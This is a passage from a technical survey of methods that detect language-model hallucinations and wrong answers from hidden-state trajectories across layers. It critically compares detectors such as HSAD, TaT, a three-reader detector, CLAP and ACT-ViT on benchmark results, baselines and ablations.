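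Distance had a mean AUROC of 0.58 and angle 0.67. Angle did better than the measures of output confidence, the best of which reached 0.59. The results for distance varied widely, though. On the AIME problems, it scored 0.795 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.295 for Qwen3-14B. A score that far below 0.5 means the measure separates the answers fairly well but in the opposite direction, so on the same 30 problems, right answers travelled relatively further in one model and less far in the other. With so few problems each figure is rough, but distance also scored below 0.5 for both models on the route-planning puzzles.

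### A test with the right answers known

Damirchi and colleagues tested movement measures under more favorable conditions. They ran each question's ready-made candidate answers through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and searched for rules that picked out the right one. One such rule might be to choose the candidate with the highest average velocity. They knew the right answers while they searched, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to a fair estimate of performance on new questions.

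Besides the four measures above, the researchers tried jerk (the change in acceleration between layers) and a second kind of curvature that divides the change in displacement by the squared velocity. Velocity did best. On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the answer by velocity was sometimes more accurate than choosing the one to which the model gave the highest length-adjusted probability. But no measure matched the accuracy of the probability method across all four benchmarks. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent, although most measures still beat guessing.

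Their way of joining the tokens into one long sequence might have caused the poor results, so they also tried the answer's tokens without the question, the last token alone, and an average over tokens. All three variants did worse. The average resembles the first step of CoE, which suggests that CoE's averaging would not have helped here.

The model was given the candidate answers rather than generating them, so velocity might work better during live generation. The test has one advantage over the tests of CoE because it compares right and wrong answers to the same question. When a model writes its own answers, most of its errors fall on hard questions, so a measure that tracks only the difficulty of the question can have a good AUROC.

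Damirchi and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the failure. Each measure is a single number, while a displacement consists of thousands, so two displacements of equal length can change a hidden state in completely different ways. They then trained a sequence model on the full displacements.

### HalluShift compares layers further apart

Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT*, compare layers a fixed number of steps apart instead of direct neighbours. For each token, they take the hidden states at layers l and l + r and compute two quantities:

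- The cosine similarity shows how far the state's direction has rotated.
- The Wasserstein distance shows how much the distribution of values has changed. The researchers first turn each state into a distribution with the softmax function. The distance is then the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if moving piles of earth.

The same measurements are also taken on the outputs of the attention blocks, and each is averaged over the tokens of the answer. A window of several layers smooths out small fluctuations, but it misses any detour that begins and ends inside it. With r = 2, the straight and bent paths above would look identical.

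HalluShift then adds features of the output probabilities, such as the lowest probability the model gave to its most likely token anywhere in the answer. A small neural network takes all the features together and learns from labelled examples to predict hallucination. A high score for HalluShift is therefore not evidence that movement measures work on their own.

On HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated text, HalluShift classified 99% of the summaries correctly, compared with 98% for an earlier detector that used only token probabilities. The earlier detector did better on question answering, with 95% against HalluShift's 92%. HalluShift had a clear lead only on dialogue, at 88% against 66%.

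### Where LSD's 0.96 comes from

Mir (2025), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reports an AUROC of 0.96 for separating true statements from false ones with a method called Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics (LSD). The language model is GPT-2, a small, old model with 12 layers. LSD averages GPT-2's hidden states over tokens at each layer, and a separate sentence encoder, MiniLM, turns the text into one vector. Two small trained networks map the layer averages and the MiniLM vector into a shared space, where LSD measures the cosine between them, which Mir calls "alignment".

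Training pushes the alignment, s, towards 1 for true statements and below zero for false ones. The penalty is (1 − s)² for a true statement and max(0, s + δ)² for a false one, where δ is a small margin. The alignment is therefore the output of a classifier trained on true/false labels rather than a natural property of GPT-2's path.

Mir's paper is not entirely clear about whether LSD needs a reference answer to judge a statement. The paper formally defines the MiniLM vector as an embedding of the text being tested, so LSD would need true/false labels for training but no reference answer afterwards. However, Mir also calls the vector the "ground-truth embedding" and describes it as an external standard of truth, which suggests that it encodes a correct reference answer. If the software works that way, users must already have the information they want from the detector.

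The dependence on synthetic data is clearer. The 1,000 examples mix TruthfulQA answers with synthetic pairs, such as one statement that the French Revolution began in 1789 and another that it began in 1812. The paper reports 0.959 for this mixture, but its comparison with other detectors lists the same number as a result on TruthfulQA, so it doesn't establish how well LSD does on TruthfulQA alone.

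The figure may also be too high because Mir trained the two networks on 800 of the 1,000 examples but reports the result for all 1,000. In the training details, Mir gives a balanced accuracy of only about 0.73, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect separation on unseen statements.

LSD's movement measures did not separate true statements from false ones. Mean velocity was 0.263 for both, and mean directional agreement was 0.342 for both. Removing velocity and acceleration lowered the AUROC from 0.959 to 0.938, while removing the alignment step lowered it to 0.812. Mir measured velocity in the trained space, so GPT-2's original hidden states might still differ in speed, but LSD's high score is not evidence that they do.

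### Do wrong answers travel further?

The papers do not agree on the sign of the difference.

| Study | Source of the answers | Distance across layers: wrong answers compared with right ones | Angles or turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the model itself | shorter, relative to the distance between the ends | larger angles between layers |
| Vilas and colleagues | the model itself | shorter in six of nine cases, longer in three | larger angles in seven or eight of nine cases |
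| Furuya and Tanimura | the model itself | mostly shorter in a reasoning model, little difference in another model | – |
| Damirchi and colleagues | the benchmark | no consistent rule | no consistent rule |
| Mir | the datasets | no difference | no difference |

The count for angles in the study by Vilas and colleagues is uncertain because the published AUROC and correlation for Qwen3 on the route-planning puzzles imply opposite relationships between angle and correctness.

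In studies where models wrote their own answers, the wrong answers more often had the shorter path across the layers. Furuya and Tanimura found this difference mainly near the end of the generated text and at a few depths. Even these studies are not strictly comparable, because they measure distance differently. Dividing a path's length by the straight-line distance between its ends can change which path counts as longer. For example, a path of length 3 with ends 1.5 apart has a ratio of 2, while a path of length 4 with ends 4 apart has a ratio of 1.

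The direction of measurement also matters. Vilas and colleagues measured movement along the token axis and found that activations travelled further in total when the answer was wrong. This total grows with every extra block of text, so longer chains of reasoning tend to have higher values.

The difference in distance largely disappears when the answers are supplied to the model. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added a right or a wrong one-token answer to each of 300 questions and measured how far each answer moved the hidden state from where the question alone had left it. This compares two states at the same layer, rather than states at successive layers. In six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, the average distances for right and wrong answers differed by at most 5.5%. The answers moved the state in different directions, but any two different words might do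 that. Marín proposes a control with random words but has not yet run it.

The results may differ between the two settings because of question difficulty. Damirchi and colleagues and Marín compare right and wrong answers to the same question, while the live tests compare answers to different questions, and the wrong answers probably belong to harder questions on average. If difficulty shortens the path, the live tests would find a difference even if the path carried no information about the answer itself. Researchers could check this directly with the data from Vilas and colleagues, since each model answered every problem five times and some problems must have both right and wrong answers.

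Because their sign is unstable, these measures lose their main attraction, which is that they work without labelled answers. Reversing the sign would raise Qwen3's distance score on the AIME problems from 0.295 to 0.705, but knowing to reverse it would require labelled answers from that model on similar problems. Anyone with those labels could also train a probe, which can use the direction of each displacement as well as its length.

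## What does frequency analysis of the layers find?

A path's length or average angle merges thousands of coordinates into a single number. Frequency analysis can keep the coordinates separate by treating each one as a signal that rises and falls through the layers. In *LLM Hallucination Detection*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a detector called HSAD (Hidden Signal Analysis-based Detection), which treats the layers as moments in time.

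Lie detection inspired the researchers' approach. When people make things up, the frequencies in their brain signals change, so the researchers looked for a similar change across a model's layers. The analogy is loose because a hallucination is usually a mistake rather than a lie.

### The Fourier transform

A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence of numbers as a sum of waves. For N numbers, x(0) to x(N−1), the waves complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles over the length of the sequence. The strength of the wave with k cycles is the size of

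Y(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πi·nk/N)

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine wave, so the result doesn't depend on where the peaks fall. The formula multiplies the sequence by the wave, entry by entry, and adds the products. The total is large if the sequence rises and falls in step with the wave. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) computes all these totals efficiently.

Unlike an average, the transform depends on the order of the values. For the sequence 4, 2, 4, 2, the k = 0 wave is constant, so Y(0) is the sum, 12, or four times the average. Engineers call this the DC (direct current) component. The k = 2 wave is 1, −1, 1, −1, so Y(2) is 4 − 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. The other components are zero. In the order 4, 4, 2, 2, the same numbers have the same average, but the k = 2 component becomes zero, and the k = 1 component and its mirror image, k = 3, each have size 2.83.

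### How HSAD works

HSAD examines the model's state as it produces the last token of its answer:

1. In each layer, record four vectors: the output of the attention block, the residual stream after that output is added, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream after the whole layer.
2. For each coordinate, line up the values in layer order. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each of its 4,096 coordinates gives a signal of 128 values.
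3. Apply the Fourier transform to each signal, discard the DC component and keep the size of the strongest remaining one.
4. Feed these 4,096 sizes to a small neural network trained on labelled answers to predict hallucination.

Step 3 keeps the strength of the strongest wave but not its frequency. So in the "spectral feature", a coordinate that alternates from one entry to the next can get the same score as one that drifts slowly through the whole network.

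Li and colleagues also offer a proof that one reading at the end of the answer is enough, because attention gives the last step access to all earlier tokens. But the proof only shows that the earlier tokens feed into the last step, and attention can lose information about individual vectors when it combines them in weighted sums.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers tested HSAD on answers that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to questions from four datasets. They counted an answer as a hallucination if its similarity to a reference answer, measured by a trained metric called BLEURT, was at or below a threshold. They trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the other 30%.

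HSAD's AUROCs ranged from 0.807 to 0.947, higher than all ten baselines in every test. The paper reports an improvement of more than 10 percentage points, or 0.10 in AUROC. The lead over the best baseline averages 0.13 across the eight tests, but it is below 0.10 with Llama on TriviaQA and SciQ, and only 0.012 with Qwen on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA difference could easily be due to chance, because the dataset has just 817 questions, so the test set contains about 245.

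The baselines are a bigger problem, because none of them trains on the labelled answers that HSAD learns from. Their scores also appear to come from an earlier paper, *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025). Of the 80 baseline scores, 78 are identical in the two papers, and the other two are swapped between two methods. The earlier paper tested on 25% of the questions and used a different procedure for generating answers, so HSAD and its baselines were probably scored on different answers.

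The earlier paper also includes two detectors trained on fully labelled data, which the HSAD comparison leaves out. SAPLMA is an ordinary classifier trained on the hidden states of a single layer. TSV learns a vector to add to the hidden states partway through the model, so that truthful and hallucinated answers are further apart in the last layer. The table shows their AUROCs beside HSAD's.

| Model and dataset | HSAD | Best baseline in the HSAD paper | SAPLMA | TSV, all labels |
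|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.887 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.921 | 0.734 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 0.947 | 0.766 | 0.815 | 0.848 |
| Qwen, NQ Open | 0.883 | 0.657 | 0.679 | 0.762 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.855 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.867 | 0.802 | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Llama, SciQ | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.886 |
| Llama, NQ Open | 0.807 | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.780 |

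TSV beats HSAD in four of the eight tests, although TSV classifies answers from the last layer alone. HSAD beats SAPLMA in all eight, but by only 0.008 on TruthfulQA with Qwen. On the other three Qwen datasets, HSAD clearly leads both methods, so access to labels may not fully explain its advantage. But the comparison is rough because the answers probably differ here too.

Two other results suggest that the baselines were too weak. HaloScope is the best baseline in five of the eight tests, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu found it to be near chance on freely generated text. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report an average AUROC of 0.952 for simple single-layer probes in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, though they tested the probes on supplied answers.

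### What the ablations test

Li and colleagues ran an ablation to test how much the Fourier transform contributes to their method. They replaced the strongest component with the largest value in each coordinate's signal, and detection got worse. They conclude that changes between layers carry essential information.

But the largest value is a poor substitute. It is 3 for the signal 3, 1, 2, 0 and 0 for the signal −3, −1, −2, 0, although both signals vary equally. The strongest Fourier component has size 4 for both. The ablation therefore shows that one summary works better than another, but the reason may have nothing to do with frequency. A fairer test would give the same network each coordinate's average over the layers, or all the original values.

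Another ablation used random subsets of the layers. Performance rose with the number of layers and levelled off when all were included. This suggests that using several layers helps, but a detector that ignored their order could improve in the same way.

The researchers also compared reading positions at the start, middle and end of both the question and the answer, and the end of the answer worked best. Almost any detector should do better there, because at earlier positions the model has not yet written the words that determine the label.

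The longer Chinese version of the paper adds an experiment in which Li and colleagues masked some coordinates with large frequency components while the model was generating text. The model then failed questions it had previously answered correctly, or switched from Chinese to English. They take this as evidence that the spectral features matter for generation. However, these coordinates may simply have large values, and masking them could disrupt a model whatever their frequencies. Masking an equal number of other coordinates with similarly large values would help separate the two explanations.

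### A frequency created by the layout

HSAD places four kinds of vector side by side in every layer, which can by itself create a regular pattern. The paper doesn't discuss this problem, but an invented example shows it.

Suppose a model has two layers, and at one coordinate both layers have the same four values:

- 3 in the residual stream after the layer
- 1 in the feed-forward output
- 2 in the residual stream after attention
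- 0 in the attention output

The signal is 3, 1, 2, 0, 3, 1, 2, 0. (HSAD stacks the values from last to first, which doesn't affect the sizes of the components.) Nothing changes from one layer to the next, yet the component for k = 4 is

3 − 1 + 2 − 0 + 3 − 1 + 2 − 0 = 8

Apart from the average, the only other components have size 2.83. HSAD would record 8 for this coordinate, although the signal does not change from layer to layer. With 32 identical layers, it would record 128.

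The numbers are slightly unrealistic, since the residual stream after each block should equal its previous value plus the block's output. Changing the attention output from 0 to −1 fixes this. The residual stream then goes from 3 to 2 after attention and back to 3 after the feed-forward block, and the component grows to 10.

In a real model, subtracting a block's output from the residual stream after the block gives the residual stream before it. The alternating component is therefore the sum of the coordinate's values before every block, which is 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 10 in the corrected example. The order of the values doesn't affect this sum. The alternating component is likely to be the strongest component for coordinates that keep the same sign through the layers and change little at each block. For those coordinates, HSAD would in effect be using a total over the layers, and its order-sensitive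 transform would contribute nothing.

None of this makes HSAD's scores wrong, and other coordinates may well have strong components that depend on order. But the results need a control, such as applying the transform only to the residual stream after each layer, or checking whether HSAD does just as well with the layers shuffled. The English version of the paper announces a test of combining the four kinds of vector but doesn't describe one.

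### Spectral methods that follow the tokens

No other group appears to have published a replication of HSAD, and it is not among the 22 detectors that Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared. Several other detectors are also called "spectral", but in the linear algebra sense, where a spectrum is a set of numbers that describe a matrix, such as its eigenvalues. When the matrix describes how data vary, a few large eigenvalues mean that most of the variation lies in a few directions, and a flatter spectrum means that it is spread over many (Ettori, 2026, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*).

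*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the token axis. As a model generates text, the detector joins the hidden states from several layers into one vector per token. It collects the most recent vectors in a sliding window, computes the eigenvalues and summarizes them in 22 numbers. A recurrent network then processes the summaries in order. The best version reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.94 on seven models with up to seven billion parameters.

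However, the labels may have made the task easy. For each source passage, the model answered one question about the passage and one unrelated question generated by another model. Answers to the unrelated questions counted as hallucinated, and a third model checked the answers for consistency. The detector could therefore succeed by recognizing that a question doesn't fit its passage, even if it couldn't detect a false statement in an answer to a relevant question.

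In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) propose a much simpler measure. They take the hidden states of all the text's tokens at one layer, arrange them as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values. The D-Score is the number of singular values above a set fraction of the largest one. If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 1, and the fraction is a quarter, the D-Score is 3.

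The idea is that an unsupported claim leads the model to represent both the claim and some sign of conflict with what it has learned, which adds directions to the hidden states. The researchers prove that extra directions must raise the score if they are strong enough and at right angles to the existing ones. Whether hallucinations produce such directions has to be tested, and the results are modest. On FAVA, a benchmark of factual errors in model outputs, the AUROC was between 0.629 and 0.670 for three models. On summaries from RAGTruth, which tests whether a text is supported by its source, it was between 0.573 and 0.615. These figures are for the best layer of each model, so they may be optimistic.

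Text length may explain part of the effect. The score cannot exceed the number of tokens, and a longer text is more likely to contain an error. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long or varied texts could raise the score, and they recommend checking results separately for texts of different lengths.

They also call the series of token states a "hidden trajectory", but the D-Score does not depend on their order, because swapping the columns of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged. The score measures how widely a set of states is spread, so it cannot provide evidence about movement along either axis.

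*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "frequency" in another sense and computes how tightly connected a graph is at each layer. In the final layer, semantic hallucinations had higher connectivity than factual text, by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. If the values follow a normal distribution, this difference corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.58 to 0.66.

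### Wavelets across the layers

Among later papers, *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to HSAD in its use of depth. It compares the same word in literal and metaphorical sentences, such as "crushed" when a weight crushed a box and when news crushed someone's hopes. Each hidden state is projected onto a direction chosen to separate the two uses. This gives one number per layer, so the signal cannot contain the four-step pattern that HSAD's layout creates.

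They then applied a wavelet transform, which uses short waves centred on each layer instead of waves that span all the layers. The transform shows how much the signal fluctuates at different scales near each layer. Their measure, conditional scale entropy, is high when the fluctuations are spread over many scales. Multiplying all the layer updates by the same number doesn't change this entropy, so it depends on the pattern of the updates and not their overall size.

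In all five models, from 124 million to 20 billion parameters, metaphors had higher entropy over a run of early to middle layers. A control with ten pairs of literal sentences of different complexity showed no such effect in GPT-2 Medium. The measure can therefore detect a difference in how a word is used, but the difference is small. Entropies in GPT-2 Medium ranged from 2.2 to 3.1, and the two conditions differed only in the second decimal place. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation for vivid metaphors and half that for everyday ones, which is too small to classify single sentences reliably.

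Other frequency measures were less stable. Wavelet energy was lower for metaphors in GPT-2 Medium, but the two largest models showed no difference. A measure of how evenly the update energy is distributed changed direction in GPT-2 Medium when Chakrabarti and colleagues increased the number of sentence pairs from 10 to 25. The sign of the simple distance measures also depends on the model and the task. The researchers suggest multi-step reasoning as a future application, but they have not tested whether any of their measures can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

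## Do trained sequence models find a signal that carries over to new tasks?

A trained detector can use the direction of each displacement, but it may also learn quirks of its training set. The important test is therefore whether it also works on other benchmarks.

### How Truth as a Trajectory works

After their search for simple movement rules failed, Damirchi and colleagues trained a detector called Truth as a Trajectory (TaT). For each candidate answer to a multiple-choice question, TaT feeds the sequence of displacements from every token and layer to a small network called an LSTM, which outputs the probability that the candidate is correct.

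An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one entry at a time and keeps a running memory, usually of 128 numbers in each of TaT's two or three LSTM layers. At step n, it updates each number c in the memory as follows:

c(n) = k(n) · c(n−1) + i(n) · g(n)

Here g(n) is new content, k(n) is the share of the old value to keep, and i(n) is the share of the new content to add. The LSTM computes all three from the current entry and its previous output, using weights it learned in training. For example, if the old value is 0.8, k(n) is 0.5, g(n) is −0.3 and i(n) is 1, the new value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.1. Information from an early token can stay in the memory for thousands of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, a text of 100 tokens takes 3,200 steps. The result also depends on the order of the entries.

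### Transfer between benchmarks

Damirchi and colleagues trained TaT on one of eight benchmarks at a time and tested it on the other seven and on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the last token of each candidate at the middle layer. The table shows average percent accuracy on the benchmarks not used in training. The last column leaves out StoryCloze and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage.

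| Training set | Probe | TaT | TaT's lead | Lead without StoryCloze and BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 70.5 | 79.3 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.0 | 76.3 | 5.3 | −0.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 65.1 | 76.8 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 62.6 | 68.9 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Social IQa (people's motives) | 59.2 | 64.9 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
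| CosmosQA (everyday narratives) | 69.1 | 73.9 | 4.8 | −0.9 |
| BoolQ | 50.6 | 53.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 69.6 | 0.8 | −6.6 |

TaT has a higher average than the probe from every training set, but just over half of its lead comes from StoryCloze and most of the rest from BoolQ. On the other benchmarks, TaT's lead averages only 0.8 points, and the probe scores higher in 26 of the 49 comparisons. One of TaT's losses is 16.5 points, on CommonsenseQA after training on Social IQa, although Damirchi and colleagues describe its losses as few and marginal.

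It is also strange that TaT scored higher on BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge (96.9%) than after training on BoolQ itself (85.1%). An unintended cue in how the yes/no answers were laid out could explain this, so the result needs checking. After training on BoolQ, neither detector did well on other datasets.

The choice of the middle layer doesn't explain the probe's lower averages. When the researchers tried each of the top 16 layers for three of the training sets, the best layer raised the probe's average by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. But unlike the probe, TaT also reads every token, including the question, and can learn nonlinear patterns, so its lead may not come from tracking movement between layers.

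Llama-3.1-8B averaged 75.7% when it answered the questions itself with a few worked examples in its prompt. TaT beat this average when trained on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy or OpenBookQA, three of the eight training sets. After training on ARC-Easy, TaT also beat LoRA, which fine-tunes the language model through a small set of extra weights, on four of five new benchmarks. The linear probe beat both on two of those four.

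The results for Qwen2.5-14B were more convincing. TaT beat the probe on every new benchmark tested, and its average lead ranged from 9 to 17 points across three training sets. However, the test covered only four benchmarks.

Damirchi and colleagues wrote in the preprint that TaT uncovers "geometric invariants" of valid reasoning. In the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, they wrote of "structural patterns" instead, which suits the uneven results better.

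### Toxicity and cost

Damirchi and colleagues also tested whether TaT could tell hostile text from text that merely contains offensive words. They trained it to detect toxic language on RealToxicityPrompts, then tested how well it transferred to ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate speech that is hard to detect from keywords.

On ToxiGen, TaT beat the linear probe on all four language models, by 4.6 to 19.2 points. But subtraction helped little on this new data, since the same LSTM reading the hidden states themselves came within 2.3 points of TaT on three models and beat it on Qwen2.5-14B. On the familiar data of the standard RealToxicityPrompts test, subtraction lowered accuracy on all four models. Toxicity is also a property of the text, so a trajectory detector can transfer well without picking up anything about reasoning.

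TaT is small and fast compared with the language model. Its LSTM has 4.76 million weights, about 0.06% as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and it added 16% to the running time (10.5 milliseconds on top of 64). Damirchi and colleagues expect the overhead to be smaller if the detector runs alongside the model's layers. Storing the hidden states of a 100-token text takes about 27 megabytes at two bytes per number, while a single-layer probe needs only one vector.

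### What subtraction removes

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, an August 2026 paper from the same institute in Adelaide, points out a weakness in TaT. Subtraction removes stable information about an answer's wording, but it also removes information about the state in which a change takes place. For example, a token that moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2) has the same displacement, (0, 2), as one that moves from (5, 0) to (5, 2). The same change might mean something different in a context that supports the answer than in one that contradicts it.

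They measured both effects on ARC-Challenge, using detectors trained on it. A linear probe on one middle layer picked the right answer 68.6% of the time, and TaT did so 62.2% of the time. They then tried to predict a numerical summary of the answer's wording from what each detector used. The hidden state accounted for 8.6% of the variation in wording, while the output of TaT's LSTM accounted for 0.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the LSTM's output has 256. A small output trained to judge correctness would probably retain little information about wording even if the LSTM had read the full states.

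A detector that reads every displacement could add them up to recover each state, except for the token's starting embedding. But an LSTM with 128 memory numbers per layer can't keep an exact running total of 4,096 coordinates. Subtraction therefore makes the state harder to use, so restoring some of it could help the detector.

### A detector with three readers

The researchers do this with three small networks, or readers:

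- **Motion.** This reader is TaT's LSTM, which goes through the displacements in both directions.
- **Region.** This reader records roughly where the answer's last token ends up. It compresses the token's states and replaces the result with the nearest of 128 reference vectors learned in training. The output can only name one of 128 regions, so it carries at most 7 bits.
- **Direction.** This reader keeps finer detail. It compresses each state to eight numbers, processes every token of the answer, and combines the result for the last token with an average over all of them.

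The region and direction readers use six layers, from layer 8 to layer 28 in Llama-3.1-8B. They first divide each hidden state by its length, because states grow longer with depth. A final network combines the three outputs into one score per candidate, and the detector picks the highest-scoring candidate.

The paper measures selection accuracy, the share of questions for which the right candidate scores higher than every wrong one. It also reruns TaT and a linear probe on the same questions, this time choosing the probe's layer on held-out questions from the training benchmark. The averages below cover only benchmarks the detector was not trained on.

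| Training set | Probe | TaT | Three readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

When trained on ARC-Challenge, TaT now does slightly worse than the probe, whereas it originally led by 8.8 points. It beats the probe when trained on each of the other five sets. Its average lead across all six is 5.7 points, close to the 6.5 points that Damirchi and colleagues found for the same sets.

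The averages are similar, but TaT's advantage on individual datasets differs widely between the original experiments and the rerun. On StoryCloze, TaT's lead shrank from 24 points to 2.5, mainly because the probe did much better in the rerun. On CommonsenseQA, TaT trailed by 4.9 points in the original experiments and led by 12.8 in the rerun.

The scoring may be part of the reason. If the original experiments compared each candidate with a fixed cut-off, a probe whose scores all shifted upwards on a new benchmark would make many mistakes, even if it still ranked the right answer first. Selection accuracy depends only on the ranking. The rerun also used a somewhat different set of benchmarks.

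TaT's advantage disappeared on two other models. Averaged over three training sets and eight benchmarks, it scored about the same as the probe on Qwen2.5-14B (68.6% against 68.8%) and lower on Qwen3-30B-A3B (71.6% against 74.1%). When trained on ARC-Challenge, TaT trailed the probe by 11 points on Qwen2.5-14B, although Damirchi and colleagues had found it clearly ahead with the same model and training set. Together, the two papers don't show that displacements reliably transfer better than one well-chosen layer.

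The evidence for the three-reader detector is stronger. On new benchmarks, it scored 7 to 12 points higher than TaT and 10 to 21 points higher than the probe, and it had the highest average on all three models. Retraining it with different random seeds changed its averages by about a point at most. A larger LSTM still scored lower, even with five times as many weights as the whole three-reader detector.

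Most of the gain seems to come from the direction reader. A variant trained on ARC-Challenge gives a separate score for each reader. The direction reader alone chose the correct answer 73.2% of the time, the motion reader alone 59.4%, and all three readers together 75.1%. The direction reader has fewer than 38,000 weights, while the motion reader has 4.7 million. The direction reader uses hidden states from several layers but doesn't process them as a sequence. The depth of those layers matters a good deal, since six layers from the middle third of the network gave better results on the reasoning benchmarks than all 32.

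### The model's own probabilities

The researchers next tested the detectors on factual errors, without further training. FACTOR offers four completions of a passage, and each wrong one changes a single fact. VitaminC tests the ability to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The table shows the detectors' selection accuracy, averaged over the three training sets that had transferred best. The last column shows the accuracy of choosing the candidate to which Llama-3.1-8B gives the highest average log-probability per token.

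| Test set | Probe | TaT | Three readers | Model's own likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 30.0 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.9 |
| FACTOR, news | 31.2 | 44.9 | 58.2 | 72.3 |
| FACTOR, expert | 55.5 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| VitaminC | 62.3 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 65.1 |

The three-reader detector beats the other two detectors on every set, which the researchers take as evidence that it detects correctness in general. But on all three FACTOR sets, the model's own likelihood beats it by 5 to 14 points. Anyone who can run the detector can also compute the likelihood, which requires no training. The detector might still provide information that the likelihood lacks, but showing that would require testing the two together.

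On the reasoning benchmarks, the likelihood averaged 55.1%, against 73.1% for the three-reader detector. This comparison favours the detector, because it was trained on thousands of labelled questions while the model was given no examples. In the tests by Damirchi and colleagues, putting worked examples in the prompt raised Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 50.1% to 65.3%. A fairer baseline would therefore give the model some examples from the detector's training set.

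The researchers left out TriviaQA and HaluEval because always choosing the shortest answer scored 88.8% and 95.9% on them. On all the remaining benchmarks, this rule scored below chance, and on OpenBookQA it scored 3.8%, where chance is 25%. Length may still be informative, because a score that low could mean that the right answer tends to be longer. It could also mean that several candidates often tie for shortest. Testing a rule that always chooses the longest answer would help to settle this.

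TaT and the three-reader detector both judge answers supplied to the model. Damirchi and colleagues leave the model's own reasoning to future work. The three-reader detector has also been tested only on ranking candidate answers to the same question, whereas a user with a single answer needs a score that is comparable across questions.

### Attention over the layers

Other designs have been tested on answers that the examined model wrote. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAP, a detector that takes the hidden state of the answer's last token from every layer. CLAP compresses each state to 128 numbers and passes them to a small transformer, whose attention can weight the layers differently for each answer. The transformer combines the layers' information in an extra summary vector, from which a linear classifier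 predicts hallucination. Unlike TaT, CLAP uses the states themselves and processes all the layers at once.

CLAP improved only slightly on simpler probes. On the models' most likely answers to two sets of trivia questions and one set of reasoning questions, its average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.008 higher than the best rival's for three of five models. On Gemma-2B, a probe on the attention outputs did better. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the entropy of the output probabilities did better, scoring 0.697 to CLAP's 0.681. CLAP did somewhat better when its training data included several answers to each question, some right and some wrong.

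Suresh and colleagues also tested 20 transfers between datasets. Compared with the single layer that worked best on the training data, CLAP's AUROC was 1.3% to 3.6% higher on four models and 1.6% lower on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even with these gains, CLAP can score only slightly better than guessing. On Llama-7B, it scored 0.574 and 0.558 in two transfers from general trivia to questions about which country a city is in.

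Even an imperfect detector can be useful. When three models replaced only the answers that CLAP flagged, using an alternative method of choosing words, the average share of non-hallucinated answers rose from 42.1% to 53.8%. Using the alternative method for every answer raised the share to 49.1%.

### The grid as an image

CLAP uses a single token, which may not be the most informative one. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for many combinations of layer and token and found that the best combination varied between models. On questions about film casts, the signal was strongest at the first token of the answer in a middle layer for Mistral-7B, and near the end of the answer in the final layers for Qwen2.5-7B.

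Their detector, ACT-ViT, therefore takes in the whole grid of layers and tokens and treats it like an image. Each position in the grid is a pixel, and the thousands of numbers in its hidden state take the place of the pixel's red, green and blue values. The method has three stages:

1. Shrink the grid by dividing the layers into eight bands and keeping the largest value of each coordinate within each band.
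2. Convert the hidden states to a common format with a linear map, called an adapter, that is specific to each language model.
3. Pass the result to a vision transformer, a network designed for images, which predicts whether the answer is correct.

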